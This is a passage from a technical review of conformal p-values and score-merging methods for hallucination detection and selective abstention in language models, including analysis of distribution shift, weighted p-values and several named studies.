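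Other work on language models does report error rates at preset limits. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (Ye, 2025) computes one conformal p-value for each answer option, based on how often the model chooses it in 20 attempts. The null hypothesis is that the option is correct. At a preset limit of 10%, averaged over seven models, the method excluded the correct option in 8.8% to 9.1% of cases on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and in 9.7% to 9.9% on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The printed formula counts only calibration scores strictly above the new one, so ties could push the error over the limit, but these average rates stayed under it. *E-valuator* (2025), a method that monitors the steps of a language-model agent, also kept its measured false-alarm rate within every limit tested on three sets of maths and exam questions.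 Both results support calibration with one score or verifier, but neither tests the merged rule.

### Calibrating on both collections together

Each collection contains only 2,500 to 3,700 good prompts, depending on the model, so Li and colleagues also pooled CoQA and TriviaQA and drew 3,000 calibration prompts from the combined set. The merged test's power rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points in seven of the eight settings, compared with using 1,000 prompts from one collection, but fell by 3.6 points for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. They conclude that calibration prompts from another distribution can produce reasonable p-values and sometimes help.

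This conclusion holds for ranking prompts, but the experiment doesn't support it for the false-rejection rate because it again used a tuned threshold. A pooled calibration set controls that rate for prompts drawn from the same mixture. But if good prompts from one collection tend to have higher scores, a shared threshold rejects too many of them and too few from the other collection.

The results for lexical similarity on Llama-2-13B imply that a shared threshold rejects more than 10% of good prompts in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other. With a separate threshold for each collection, the score detects 66.6% of bad prompts on CoQA and 16.6% on TriviaQA. Because TriviaQA has more bad prompts, the two thresholds together detect less than 41.6% of all bad prompts, the average of the two rates. A single threshold for the combined set detects 52.0%, so it must be looser than at least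 one of the separate thresholds, which were already as loose as a 10% false-rejection rate allowed.

### From detection power to wrong answers

The formula from the first section converts detection power into selective risk, which here is the share of bad prompts among those the model answers. The table assumes that 30% of the prompts that reach the model are bad and that the false-rejection rate is 10%.

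| Questions and model | Worst single score | Best single score | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 22% | 16% | 17% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 6% | 5% |

For the merged test on CoQA, the risk is 0.3 × 0.4279 / (0.3 × 0.4279 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16.9%. Without abstention, it would be 30% in both rows. With the same rule and false-rejection rate, about one in six answered prompts is bad on CoQA and about one in eighteen on TriviaQA.

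In the experiments, far more than 30% of prompts were bad. Each dataset had at most 3,700 good prompts, so at least 54% of the 7,983 CoQA prompts and at least 63% of the 9,960 TriviaQA prompts were bad. At those shares, the merged test would have a selective risk of at least 35% for Mistral-7B on CoQA and at least 18% for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA.

These figures count bad prompts, not wrong answers. A prompt with 17 acceptable answers out of 20 is bad, although a random answer to it is acceptable 85% of the time. A good prompt can produce an unacceptable answer up to 10% of the time. The share of wrong answers could therefore be higher or lower than the selective risk calculated here.

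*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reverses the hypotheses and bounds the probability of passing a hallucination as truthful. This guarantees a minimum detection power, which the test of Li and colleagues cannot do, but it does not determine the selective risk. Suppose 30% of all prompts are bad and the reversed test passes exactly 10% of them. If it passes 60% of the good prompts, the selective risk is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.42) = 6.7%. If it passes only 10% of the good prompts, the risk is 30%, the same as without any test.

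### Errors in the labels

The guarantee also depends on labels that ROUGE-L assigns. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE, at the same threshold of 0.3, with human judgments of 200 answers by a Mistral model. When ROUGE marked an answer as a hallucination, people usually agreed, but ROUGE missed many of the hallucinations they found. Wrong answers can therefore pass as acceptable, so bad prompts can enter the calibration set. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed, so it does not show how common these errors are overall.

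Such contamination usually makes the test too cautious. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that outliers in the calibration set tend to have high scores, which raise the p-values of new inputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration prompts are bad and have the 50 highest scores. A test with a single score and a limit of 10% would then reject only about 5.3% of good prompts, and it would detect fewer bad ones. Outliers with unusually low scores would instead raise the false-rejection rate above the limit, but only to 10.5% if all 50 bad prompts had the lowest scores.

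A bad prompt in the calibration set could plausibly have low scores, because it enters only if at least 18 of its 20 answers overlap with the reference, and such answers will often overlap with one another too. A model that repeats "12 March 1909" would produce this kind of prompt. This would do little harm to the false-rejection rate, but the error would go unnoticed, because all four scores would also look normal when a customer asked the question.

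The opposite labelling error, where ROUGE-L marks correct answers as wrong because of their wording, can do more damage to the false-rejection rate. It keeps good prompts out of the calibration set, probably those with long or varied answers, which also tend to have higher lexical scores. Suppose ROUGE-L mislabels a fifth of all good prompts this way, and the test rejects half of those but 10% of the rest. The true false-rejection rate is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. The theorem would still hold for prompts that ROUGE-L labels as good, and a benchmark with the same labels would count the extra rejections as detections. Li and colleagues had a related problem with FactCHD, another dataset, where ROUGE-L scores were so low that they could not find enough good prompts.

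They suggest using a language model as the judge instead, and newer detectors do this. One of them, *CHORD* (2026), has a judge sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then counts both correct answers and abstentions as good. A calibration set built this way would include prompts where the model says it does not know, so the null hypothesis would become that the model either answers correctly or abstains.

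The judge's instructions also affect the labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared seven language-model judges with human labels. Judges told to check whether an answer is faithful to the reference often marked correct answers as hallucinations, for example when an answer added true information that a short reference did not contain. For most judges, this bias fell substantially when they were told to check factual correctness and to distinguish claims the reference contradicts from claims it omits.

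## Rank-based and learned fusion in language tasks

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli calibrated their hallucination test only on good prompts. Other systems that combine uncertainty scores for text also use labelled mistakes, either to weight the scores or to set the threshold for abstaining. These labels can improve detection, and they make it possible to limit how many wrong answers users receive.

### Ranks with a switch

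Density scores are suited to detecting messages unlike the training data, and softmax confidence to detecting familiar messages that fit two topics. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, combined the two in a method called HUQ. It replaces each score with its rank R in a set D of known messages, with higher ranks for more suspicious scores. If U_E is the density score and U_A the softmax score, the fused score is

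- R(U_A, D_fam) for a familiar message, meaning one with U_E ≤ δ_min, if U_A ≤ δ_max. The rank is taken only among the familiar messages in D.
- R(U_A, D) for a familiar message with U_A > δ_max, which counts as ambiguous.
- (1 − a)·R(U_E, D) + a·R(U_A, D) for every other message.

The thresholds δ_min and δ_max and the weight a come from validation data with known errors.

These ranks are closely related to conformal p-values. The bank's message has p-values of 0.012 for density and 0.200 for confidence, so it scores above 988 of the 999 calibration messages on density and above 800 on confidence. With a = 0.5, its fused score is 894. Averaging the two p-values would order unfamiliar messages the same way. HUQ does not control an error rate by itself, but the bank could calibrate its output on fresh messages, as with any other fixed fused score.

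Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ with two small language models, ELECTRA and BERT, on eight datasets, five of them for detecting toxic language. They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, which adds up the errors among the answers kept as the classifier answers more messages, starting with those it is surest of, so lower values are better. With the Mahalanobis distance as the density score, HUQ beat both of its components on six of the eight datasets for each model. On newsgroup posts with ELECTRA, the area was 383 for HUQ, 433 for softmax confidence and 436 for the Mahalanobis distance. Some of the other gains were far smaller than the variation between training runs. HUQ added less than 5% to the computing time, whereas an ensemble of several networks added 400%.

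The switch creates jumps in the score. Suppose D contains 1,000 messages, 100 of them familiar, and δ_max is the 900th softmax score. A familiar message just below δ_max then gets a fused score of at most about 100, while one just above it gets about 900. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, replaced the three cases with one formula, HUQ-2. With both ranks divided by the size of D and written as r_E and r_A, it is proportional to

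(1 − a)·r_E²·(1 − r_A/c) + a·r_A²·(1 − r_E/c),

where validation data determine whether c is 1, 2 or 3.

This removes the jumps, but c = 1 can give low scores to messages that rank high. With a = 0.5, the bank's message gets 0.10, while a message in the middle of both rankings gets 0.125. A message that ranks highest on both scores gets zero, so the classifier would answer it first. With c = 3, the bank's message gets 0.57 and the middling one 0.21, which is the sensible order.

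The results on medical texts were mixed. The measures used run from 0 for random abstention to 1 for a perfect ranking. For assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records, HUQ-2 reached 0.34, compared with 0.26 for the best single uncertainty score. On records of outpatient visits, the original HUQ beat HUQ-2 (0.47 against 0.44), and on two small anxiety datasets the Mahalanobis distance alone beat every hybrid. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods can guarantee a high uncertainty score for a wrong prediction.

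In an independent study, *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) classified sentences in several languages as simple or complex. A combination of Mahalanobis and softmax ranks was consistently good at ranking errors, but its values were poorly calibrated as probabilities. This is expected because ranks are spread evenly whatever the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, a confidence computed as one minus the normalised rank still averages about 50%. The Mahalanobis distance alone was the most consistent across languages and measures, so the combination had no clear advantage.

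### A probe for consistent errors

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 4B, a small language model, makes many errors that it repeats in every sampled answer, so scores based on disagreement miss them. On TriviaQA, a large share of its answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including both correct answers and hallucinations.

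The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from the model's internal features whether its answer will be correct. It uses the features at the last word of the question, before the model starts to answer. Because the probe is trained on labelled answers, it can give different scores to two questions that both have zero entropy. A second logistic regression then combines the probe's output with the entropy of ten sampled answers.

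The table gives AUROC in per cent on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (open-ended medical questions). "Both" is the learned combination.

| Model | TriviaQA: entropy | TriviaQA: probe | TriviaQA: both | BioASQ: entropy | BioASQ: both | MedicalQA: entropy | MedicalQA: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.4 | 81.3 | 86.3 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.4 | 88.8 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
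| Gemma 3 4B | 75.2 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 78.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 82.3 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 62.8 |

The combination has a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone for Qwen on all three datasets and for Gemma on two, but a lower one for Llama and Ministral on all three. The average AUROC over the twelve pairs of model and dataset is 76.3% for semantic entropy alone and 75.8% for the combination. The combination does improve average AUROC for the two other entropy measures, which take less compute, although Phillips and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. With only 150 test questions per dataset, many of the individual differences are within sampling error.

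The way they trained the combination may explain part of the loss. Both regressions use the same 700 questions, so the second is fitted to the probe's predictions on its own training questions. With so many features and so few questions, the probe can look much more accurate there than it is on new questions, and the second regression then gives it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues call this a mild bias, which their regularisation reduces. But for Ministral on MedicalQA, the probe alone has an AUROC of 56.9%, and adding it to entropy lowers the AUROC by 14 points. A combination that weighted the probe by its accuracy on new questions would have almost ignored it. Fitting the second regression to held-out predictions would be a simple fix.

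Phillips and colleagues also tested whether a threshold keeps the selective risk (the share of wrong answers among those accepted) near a chosen target. They used the loosest threshold that kept this share within the target on 150 calibration questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the average gap between the target and the realised risk fell from 21.5 percentage points with entropy to 5.7 with the combined score. For Qwen it rose from 4.5 to 7.7 points, although the combined score ranked Qwen's answers better. They do not claim a conformal guarantee for this procedure, and it has none, because picking the loosest threshold that meets the target favours thresholds whose observed risk is low by chance.

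### Bounding the number of wrong answers

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2022, gives a guarantee for a closely related quantity. Suppose the bank has 999 questions with reference answers, and its model gives each answer a confidence score. At a threshold λ, the model answers only if its confidence is at least λ. The bank counts the calibration questions that the model would answer wrongly, and chooses the lowest λ for which

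(1 + number answered and wrong) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, it can allow 49 such questions. The next customer then receives a wrong answer with probability at most 5%, if their question is exchangeable with the calibration questions.

The proof is similar to the one for conformal p-values. Let λ* be the lowest threshold at which at most a share α of all 1,000 questions, including the new one, are answered and wrong. Each of the 1,000 questions is equally likely to be the new one, so at λ* the new question is answered and wrong with probability at most α. The bank does not know whether its answer to the new question is wrong, but the 1 in the formula counts it as wrong, so the bank's threshold is at least λ*. Raising the threshold never adds wrong answers, so the same bound holds at the bank's threshold.

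*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) used conformal methods to decide when a language model should abstain from answering. The model samples several answers and rates how similar they are, and this agreement serves as its confidence score. The method kept the hallucination rate within the set limit on several question-answering datasets. On Temporal Sequences, which has long responses, it abstained much less often than methods based on the model's word probabilities, and on TriviaQA it did about as well as those methods.

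The labels must come from the same source as the questions in use, and *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) specifies pairs of questions and true answers from that source. The calibration set must therefore include hard questions in their natural proportion, whereas a p-value test needs only good ones. The method also needs a rule to decide whether an answer matches the reference. The 2024 abstention method calibrates the similarity threshold for this rule separately, and *Aligning Model Properties* proposes setting both thresholds together.

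The guarantee covers the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. This share is smaller than the selective risk because questions the model declines also count in the denominator. If the model answers 600 of the 999 calibration questions and 49 of those answers are wrong, the selective risk in the sample is 8.2%.

To bound the selective risk itself, the bank can fix a threshold and test it on fresh labelled questions. If 10 of 400 answers are wrong, an exact binomial calculation puts the risk below about 4.2% with 95% confidence. The bank can try several thresholds, from strictest to loosest, without correcting for the number of tests, as long as it stops at the first that fails. Showing a selective risk of at most 5% takes at least 59 answers without an error, or 93 with one. The 150 calibration questions of Phillips and colleagues would therefore be barely enough even for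 a good score.

### The same score with four different limits

To see how much the choice of controlled quantity matters, suppose the bank's model would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. A fused score follows a standard Gaussian distribution on the 700 questions the model would get right, and a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1 on the 300 it would get wrong. The bank knows both distributions and sets the threshold to keep one quantity at exactly 5%.

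| Quantity kept at 5% | Good questions declined | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-rejection rate | 5% | 773 | 108 | 14.0% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 15% | 644 | 50 | 7.8% |
| Selective risk | 25% | 552 | 28 | 5.0% |
| Share of wrong answers let through | 36% | 462 | 15 | 3.2% |

Merged p-values limit the quantity in the first row, conformal risk control limits the second, the binomial test limits the third, and FactTest, described in the previous section, limits the fourth. HUQ could supply the score for any of these methods. Which limit suits the bank depends on whether needless refusals or wrong answers harm it more.

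### UniCR and its claim about shift

Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, propose a system called UniCR that learns the combination and then applies conformal risk control. It works in three steps:

1. Collect between 8 and 32 signals for each answer. These include the probability of its words, the agreement between repeated answers, the support it finds in retrieved documents and the results of tools such as code tests.
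2. Train a logistic regression or a small neural network on labelled answers to turn the signals into a probability of correctness.
3. Answer if this probability exceeds a threshold set on separate calibration data.

In the reported experiments, UniCR lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve by 12% to 25% on question answering and by 9% to 18% on code. At a target selective risk of 5%, the measured risk averaged 4.8% to 5.3%. Removing the repeated answers raised the area under the curve by 6% to 10%. The small neural network sometimes overfitted, so logistic regression was the default. Phillips and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain from replacing logistic regression with a neural network.

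These results are weak evidence. The paper names none of the language models it tested, leaves blanks where it refers to its full result tables, and lists placeholder e-mail addresses for eight of its nine authors.

Its formulas also do not match its claims. The loss counts questions that the model answers wrongly, which is the quantity in the second row of the table, but the paper says that this controls the selective risk. The printed threshold is the 1 − α quantile of uncertainty (one minus the probability of correctness) among the wrong calibration answers, and the system answers any question below it. For α = 5%, the system would let through 95% of wrong answers. In the example above, it would answer 985 of the 1,000 questions and get 285 of them wrong. Using the α quantile instead would give the fourth row of the table. The reported risks near 5% therefore probably came from a different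 calculation.

The abstract says that UniCR "remains valid under distribution shift", and the discussion says the guarantee holds even under extreme shift. But the paper also states that conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which a shift can break. Suppose the bank uses the threshold from the second row of the table, and the share of questions the model would get wrong then rises from 30% to 50%. Even if the score behaves as before on both kinds of question, the share answered wrongly rises from 5% to 8.3%, and the selective risk from 7.8% to 16.4%. A false-rejection rate of 5% would stay at 5% under this change, because it depends only on the good questions.

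Oehri and colleagues tested UniCR on held-out subjects and on more recent questions, and report that the risk stayed within its target. These tests don't guarantee the same result under other shifts. They also set separate thresholds for questions with much and with little support in the retrieved documents. This helps if a shift changes only how common each group is, but the new questions in each group must still be exchangeable with that group's calibration questions.

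### P-values for entropy and the probe

None of these studies compares its combination with Fisher's method or Bonferroni on the same texts. Fisher's method beat a plain average by half a point on ImageNet, but that is weak evidence about which rule would do better with two signals on text. It is safer to expect that combining scores will often protect against choosing a bad score, although the learned combination did not do so for Ministral on MedicalQA.

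Some differences follow from the formulas alone. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy has the lowest possible value, so the conformal p-value for entropy is exactly 1. Suppose the probe is suspicious and gives a p-value of 0.01. The rules then merge the two as follows:

| Rule | Merged p-value |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Simes | 0.02 |
| Fisher | 0.056 |
| Twice the average | 1 |
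| Stouffer or Cauchy | 1 |

At a 5% limit, only Bonferroni and Simes lead to abstention. Calibrating the merged score could make Fisher's method do so too, but not Stouffer's method or the Cauchy rule, because a single p-value of 1 makes their combined p-value 1 regardless of the others. A rule based on the smallest p-value is therefore the natural choice for the errors that led Phillips and colleagues to add a probe. Breaking ties at random would make Stouffer's method and the Cauchy rule usable, though the entropy p-value would still count against abstaining.

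Phillips and colleagues computed both signals for 1,000 questions on each of three datasets and four models, so a direct comparison could use their existing answers. The data would have to be split differently, though, because Bonferroni with two scores needs at least 39 good calibration questions to abstain at a 5% limit. The models answered only 17% to 23% of the MedicalQA questions correctly, which leaves about 26 to 35 good ones among the 150 set aside for calibration.

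## When test inputs no longer match the calibration data

The bank calibrates its test on last year's messages and uses it on this year's. Customers may have moved to a new app since then, or the bank may have launched products that were not in the classifier's training data. Every guarantee so far depends on the assumption that new good inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, and these changes can break it.

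### Harmful and harmless shifts

A harmful shift brings messages that the classifier should not answer, such as questions about a new savings product. The detector is meant to flag these. A harmless shift changes the messages but not whether the classifier can answer them. For example, more customers might write in dialect about lost cards.

The guarantee on the false-rejection rate concerns only good messages, so a harmful shift cannot break it. The bank still declines good messages as rarely as before, although detection power may fall and selective risk may rise. The guarantee fails when a harmless shift raises the scores of good messages. If a harmless shift lowers those scores, the bank declines fewer good messages than the limit allows and may miss more bad ones.

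The bank cannot tell from its abstention rate which of the two kinds of shift has occurred. Suppose it declined 5% of messages at first and now declines 17%. Good messages may have begun to score higher, or a fifth of all messages may now be bad and the test may be rejecting 64% of them. Labels would settle the question. If the false-rejection rate were still 5%, the test would have less than a 3% chance of rejecting ten or more of 100 recent messages known to be good.

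The choice of null hypothesis also matters. Read literally, the in-distribution null is false for every message from a changed source, so every abstention is correct and the guarantee holds trivially. Under the correctness null, a shift is harmless as long as the classifier still classifies the messages correctly. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) offers a third option for detecting outliers. The user specifies which features may change freely, and the test detects only inputs that are unusual given those features. In the paper's fraud detection example, normal transactions can differ between groups of customers, and a change in the mix of groups should not count as fraud.

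### Two domains

Suppose 90% of the good calibration messages come from the bank's website and 10% from its new app. App messages are short and full of abbreviations, so they get higher uncertainty scores even when the classifier can answer them. At the 5% threshold, the test rejects 2% of good messages from the website and 32% from the app, which averages to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

If B grows to half of the traffic, the false-rejection rate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%, even though the classifier and the messages within each domain have not changed. App users were poorly served even when the overall rate was 5%, because a marginal guarantee allows a high rate in a small group if the rate elsewhere is low.

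A general bound limits the damage. With the calibration set fixed, there is some set R of messages on which the bank abstains. Let P(R) be the probability that a good message from the calibration source falls in R, and Q(R) the same probability for a good new message. The total variation distance between the two sources is the largest possible difference between Q and P over all sets of messages, so Q(R) is at most P(R) plus this distance. Averaged over calibration sets, P(R) is at most the nominal rate. Therefore

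false-rejection rate ≤ nominal rate + total variation distance.

In the example, the set whose probability changes most is domain B, which goes from 10% to 50%. The distance is therefore 0.4, and the bound is 45%.

This bound applies once to the merged decision, however many scores go into it, because R is the set of messages that the merged rule declines. If the bank applied the bound separately to each of three scores in a Bonferroni test and added the results, it would get 3 × (1.67% + 40%) = 125%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

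Even 45% is higher than the rate can go here. No group of good messages is more than five times as common as before, so a set that had a probability of 5% now has a probability of at most 25%. The rate would reach 25% if the test rejected half of B and nothing from A.

### Weighted p-values

If the bank knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration input a weight w equal to its likelihood under the new source divided by its likelihood under the old one. Covariate shift means that some inputs become more or less common while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. (Angelopoulos and colleagues also illustrate it with two groups whose frequencies change.) Tibshirani and colleagues used the weights for prediction intervals, and Jin and Candès for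 p-values. With larger scores more suspicious, the weighted p-value is

p = (w_new + total weight of calibration inputs with Sᵢ ≥ S_new) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration inputs).

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. In the example, a message from A has weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and one from B has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. With 900 calibration messages from A and 100 from B, the weights in each domain sum to 500.

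Suppose 17 calibration messages from A and 32 from B score at least as high as a new message from B. The ordinary p-value is (1 + 49)/1,001 = 0.050, so the bank would narrowly abstain. The weighted p-value is (5 + 9.4 + 160)/1,005 = 0.174, so the bank answers.

The proof resembles the rank argument for ordinary p-values. Suppose we pool the new message with the calibration messages and don't know which one is new. If the new message is good, each message in the pool is the new one with probability proportional to its weight. The p-value is at most t only if the new message is among the top-scoring messages that together hold at most a share t of the total weight, and this has probability at most t.

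The weights depend on the messages, not on their scores, so the same weights work for density, distance, confidence and any fused score. For the correctness null, the bank can compute the weights from all messages instead of only the correctly sorted ones, if the chance of a correct answer to any given message has not changed. Restricting the data to correctly sorted messages then multiplies each message's old and new likelihoods by the same chance, so the weights change only by a constant factor, and Tibshirani and colleagues point out that constant factors cancel.

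Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which here gives 1,000²/2,778 = 360 out of 1,000. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule on measurements of aerofoil noise. The weighted method's results varied between random splits of the data about as much as those of an unweighted method with as many calibration points as the effective sample size.

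Large weights also worsen the resolution limit. A message from B cannot get a p-value below 5/1,005 = 0.0050, even if it outscores every calibration message. With eleven scores, Bonferroni multiplies this minimum by 11 to give 0.055, so the bank could never abstain on a message from B at the 5% level.

### Estimating the weights

The bank rarely knows the likelihood ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from recent unlabelled ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being recent, the input's estimated weight is c/(1 − c).

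In the aerofoil experiment, intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. The test was favourable because it had five input variables and an artificial shift of exactly the form assumed by logistic regression, one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being recent, which makes its weight infinite, so the forest's probabilities were capped at 0.99.

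This method is risky for a detector because recent traffic includes the bad messages. Suppose the bank trains the classifier on equal numbers of calibration and recent messages, so that 1,000 calibration weights add up to about 1,000. If the classifier gives a question about the new savings product a probability of 0.99 or higher of being recent, the question's weight is capped at 0.99/0.01 = 99. The p-value is then at least 99/1,099 = 0.09, and the bank answers the question however suspicious its scores are. AdaDetect, the screening method described earlier, uses the same kind of classifier but treats a message that looks recent as more suspicious.

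The bank is safer estimating weights only from features whose changes it considers harmless. If the distribution of messages within each domain stays the same, the likelihood ratio depends only on the domain, as in a case that Tibshirani and colleagues describe. The bank then has to estimate only B's share of good messages, instead of a density ratio over 768 features.

Jin and Candès show that if every estimated weight is within a factor of γ of its true value, the false-rejection rate for a single input at a nominal rate α is at most αγ²/(1 + α(γ² − 1)). If the bank puts B's share at 40% when it is really 50%, the weights are 0.67 and 4, so γ is 1.25 and the rate is at most 7.6%. With γ = 2, the bound is 17.4%, slightly above the 17% that results from ignoring the shift in this example.

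Weighting cannot correct for a domain that is missing from the calibration set, because the set has no examples from that domain to reweight. If good messages start arriving from a new branch whose customers write in another language, the required weight is infinite and the p-value is 1. The bank must collect calibration data from the branch or accept that the test has no guarantee for the branch's messages.

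### Which merging rules still work

With the correct weights, each weighted p-value is valid for good messages from the new source. Rules that allow any dependence between the scores therefore remain valid, including Bonferroni, Simes with Hommel's correction, and twice the average p-value. The bank can also combine the scores first and compute a single weighted p-value from the result. The same proof shows that this p-value is valid, whether the scores are combined with Fisher's statistic or a learned combination fixed in advance.

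Fisher's method with its usual threshold was already doubtful, and Brown's correction now needs new covariance estimates because the dependence between scores varies with the mix of domains. Suppose two scores each reject 2% of good messages from A and 32% from B, independently within each domain. Both scores reject the same message in 1.1% of cases under the old mix and 5.1% under the new one. A correction based on the old covariances would underestimate how often both scores reject the same message.

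The theorem of Magesh and colleagues does not carry over directly either, because the Beta law behind it assumes equal weights. According to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), weighted methods guarantee coverage only on average over calibration sets, but running them at a suitably stricter level gives a guarantee for the set actually drawn. The paper extends this analysis to estimated weights and gives an example in which one small group has weight 21 and all other inputs have weight 0.99. Scaling a bound by the largest weight amounts to shrinking the calibration set by a factor of 21. However, these weights imply that the group makes up only about 0.05% of the calibration source, and the effective sample size formula reduces the set by only a sixth.

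### Screening a batch with weights

The proof that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate in a batch relied on positive dependence between the p-values. Jin and Candès prove that weights can destroy this property. A message may get a small p-value because the calibration weights happened to be small, and other messages may then get larger p-values instead of smaller ones. Jin and Candès find this most likely when more suspicious calibration inputs also have larger weights, as in domain B.

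The procedure nevertheless kept the false discovery rate within its target in all their experiments, and they prove that it does so in the limit of a large calibration set if the weights are bounded. They left open whether this always holds for finite calibration sets. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, shows that it does not always hold. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration points, eight test inputs and a target of 10%, the false discovery rate is 11.4%. The weights in this example are extreme, with the largest 137 times the smallest.

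Lim also proves a bound on the excess, but it is uninformative for a batch of 1,000 messages with 9,999 calibration messages and the bank's weights, because it allows a false discovery rate above 100%. In Lim's numerical searches, which used a simplified limiting model, the largest excess was 51% of the target, enough to raise the false discovery rate from 5% to 7.6%. That excess required a weight ratio about ten times the number of calibration points. The bank's ratio is only 9, so a large excess seems unlikely, though nobody has ruled it out.

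A bank that needs proof could use the weighted conformalized selection of Jin and Candès. For each message j, the procedure

1. treats j as an extra calibration message and recomputes the p-values of all the others;
2. runs Benjamini–Hochberg with j's own p-value set to zero and records the length Rⱼ of the resulting list;
3. keeps j as a candidate if its original p-value is at most αRⱼ/m, where m is the size of the batch.

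A final step removes some candidates, usually at random. In simulations with 250 calibration units and 100 test units, the random versions selected nearly the same units as Benjamini–Hochberg, but a version without randomness selected none. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) gives another procedure with proven control under covariate shift. Both procedures take one score per message, so the simplest approach with several scores is to combine them first.

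### Calibrating each domain separately

If the bank knows each message's domain, it can avoid weights by comparing each message only with calibration messages from the same domain. The rank argument then holds within each domain, so the false-rejection rate is at most 5% in both A and B, and therefore in any mix of the two, even if the bank does not know the mix.

To compare the methods, suppose good messages have Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, but average 1.59 higher in B. This reproduces the rates of 2% and 32%. Suppose also that bad messages score 3 higher on average than good ones from the same domain. With half of the traffic from each domain and a large calibration set, the results are:

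| Method | Good rejected, A | Good rejected, B | Good rejected, overall | Bad detected, A | Bad detected, B | Bad detected, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2% | 32% | 17% | 83% | 99% | 91% |
| Weighted p-values | 0.2% | 9.8% | 5% | 55% | 96% | 75% |
| Separate calibration | 5% | 5% | 5% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Weighting restores the overall rate by raising the common threshold, but the test then has little power in A and still rejects almost 10% of good app messages. Separate calibration detects as many bad messages as the uncorrected test, with less than a third of the false rejections, because it removes the irrelevant difference between the domains from the score.

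The main drawback of calibrating each domain separately is that each calibration set is smaller. With 100 messages from domain B, the realised false-rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points at a 5% threshold, compared with 0.7 points with 1,000 messages. Bonferroni can still combine three scores at the 5% level with 100 messages, but combining eleven would need at least 219 calibration messages from every domain.

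The method also requires the true domain, or a label that has the same meaning before and after the shift. Suppose the bank has to guess the domain and is right 90% of the time for both A and B. Half of the calibration messages it labels as B come from A, but after the shift, a tenth of the new messages it labels as B do. The new messages labeled B are therefore no longer exchangeable with the calibration messages labeled B.

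UniCR's separate thresholds have the same limitation. When the mix changes, the pooled calibration of Li, Magesh and Veeravalli resembles the first row of the table.

### Gradual drift

Sometimes the messages have no clear domains but change from month to month. For such gradual change, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) propose giving older calibration inputs less weight in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and must not depend on the data, and the new input has weight 1. The p-value formula is otherwise unchanged.

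Their theorem bounds the damage from any violation of exchangeability. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the whole sequence of inputs and the same sequence with the new input and the i-th calibration input swapped. Translated from coverage to false rejections, the bound is

false-rejection rate ≤ nominal rate + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

If the inputs are independent and the distribution of the i-th is at total variation distance vᵢ from that of the new input, then dᵢ is at most 2vᵢ − vᵢ². In the two-domain example, every vᵢ is 0.4, so the bound is 5% + 64% = 69%. The direct argument gave a lower figure, 45%, because it relies on all calibration messages coming from one source. Barber and colleagues allow each calibration input to have its own distribution, so their bound is better suited to gradual drift.

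Suppose B's share rose steadily from 10% to 50% while the bank collected its 1,000 calibration messages. With equal weights, the bound on the false-rejection rate is about 40%. If each message counts 1% less than the next newer one, the bound falls to about 12.6%, but the effective sample size drops to about 200 and the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Faster discounting would reduce both the bound and the effective sample size further.

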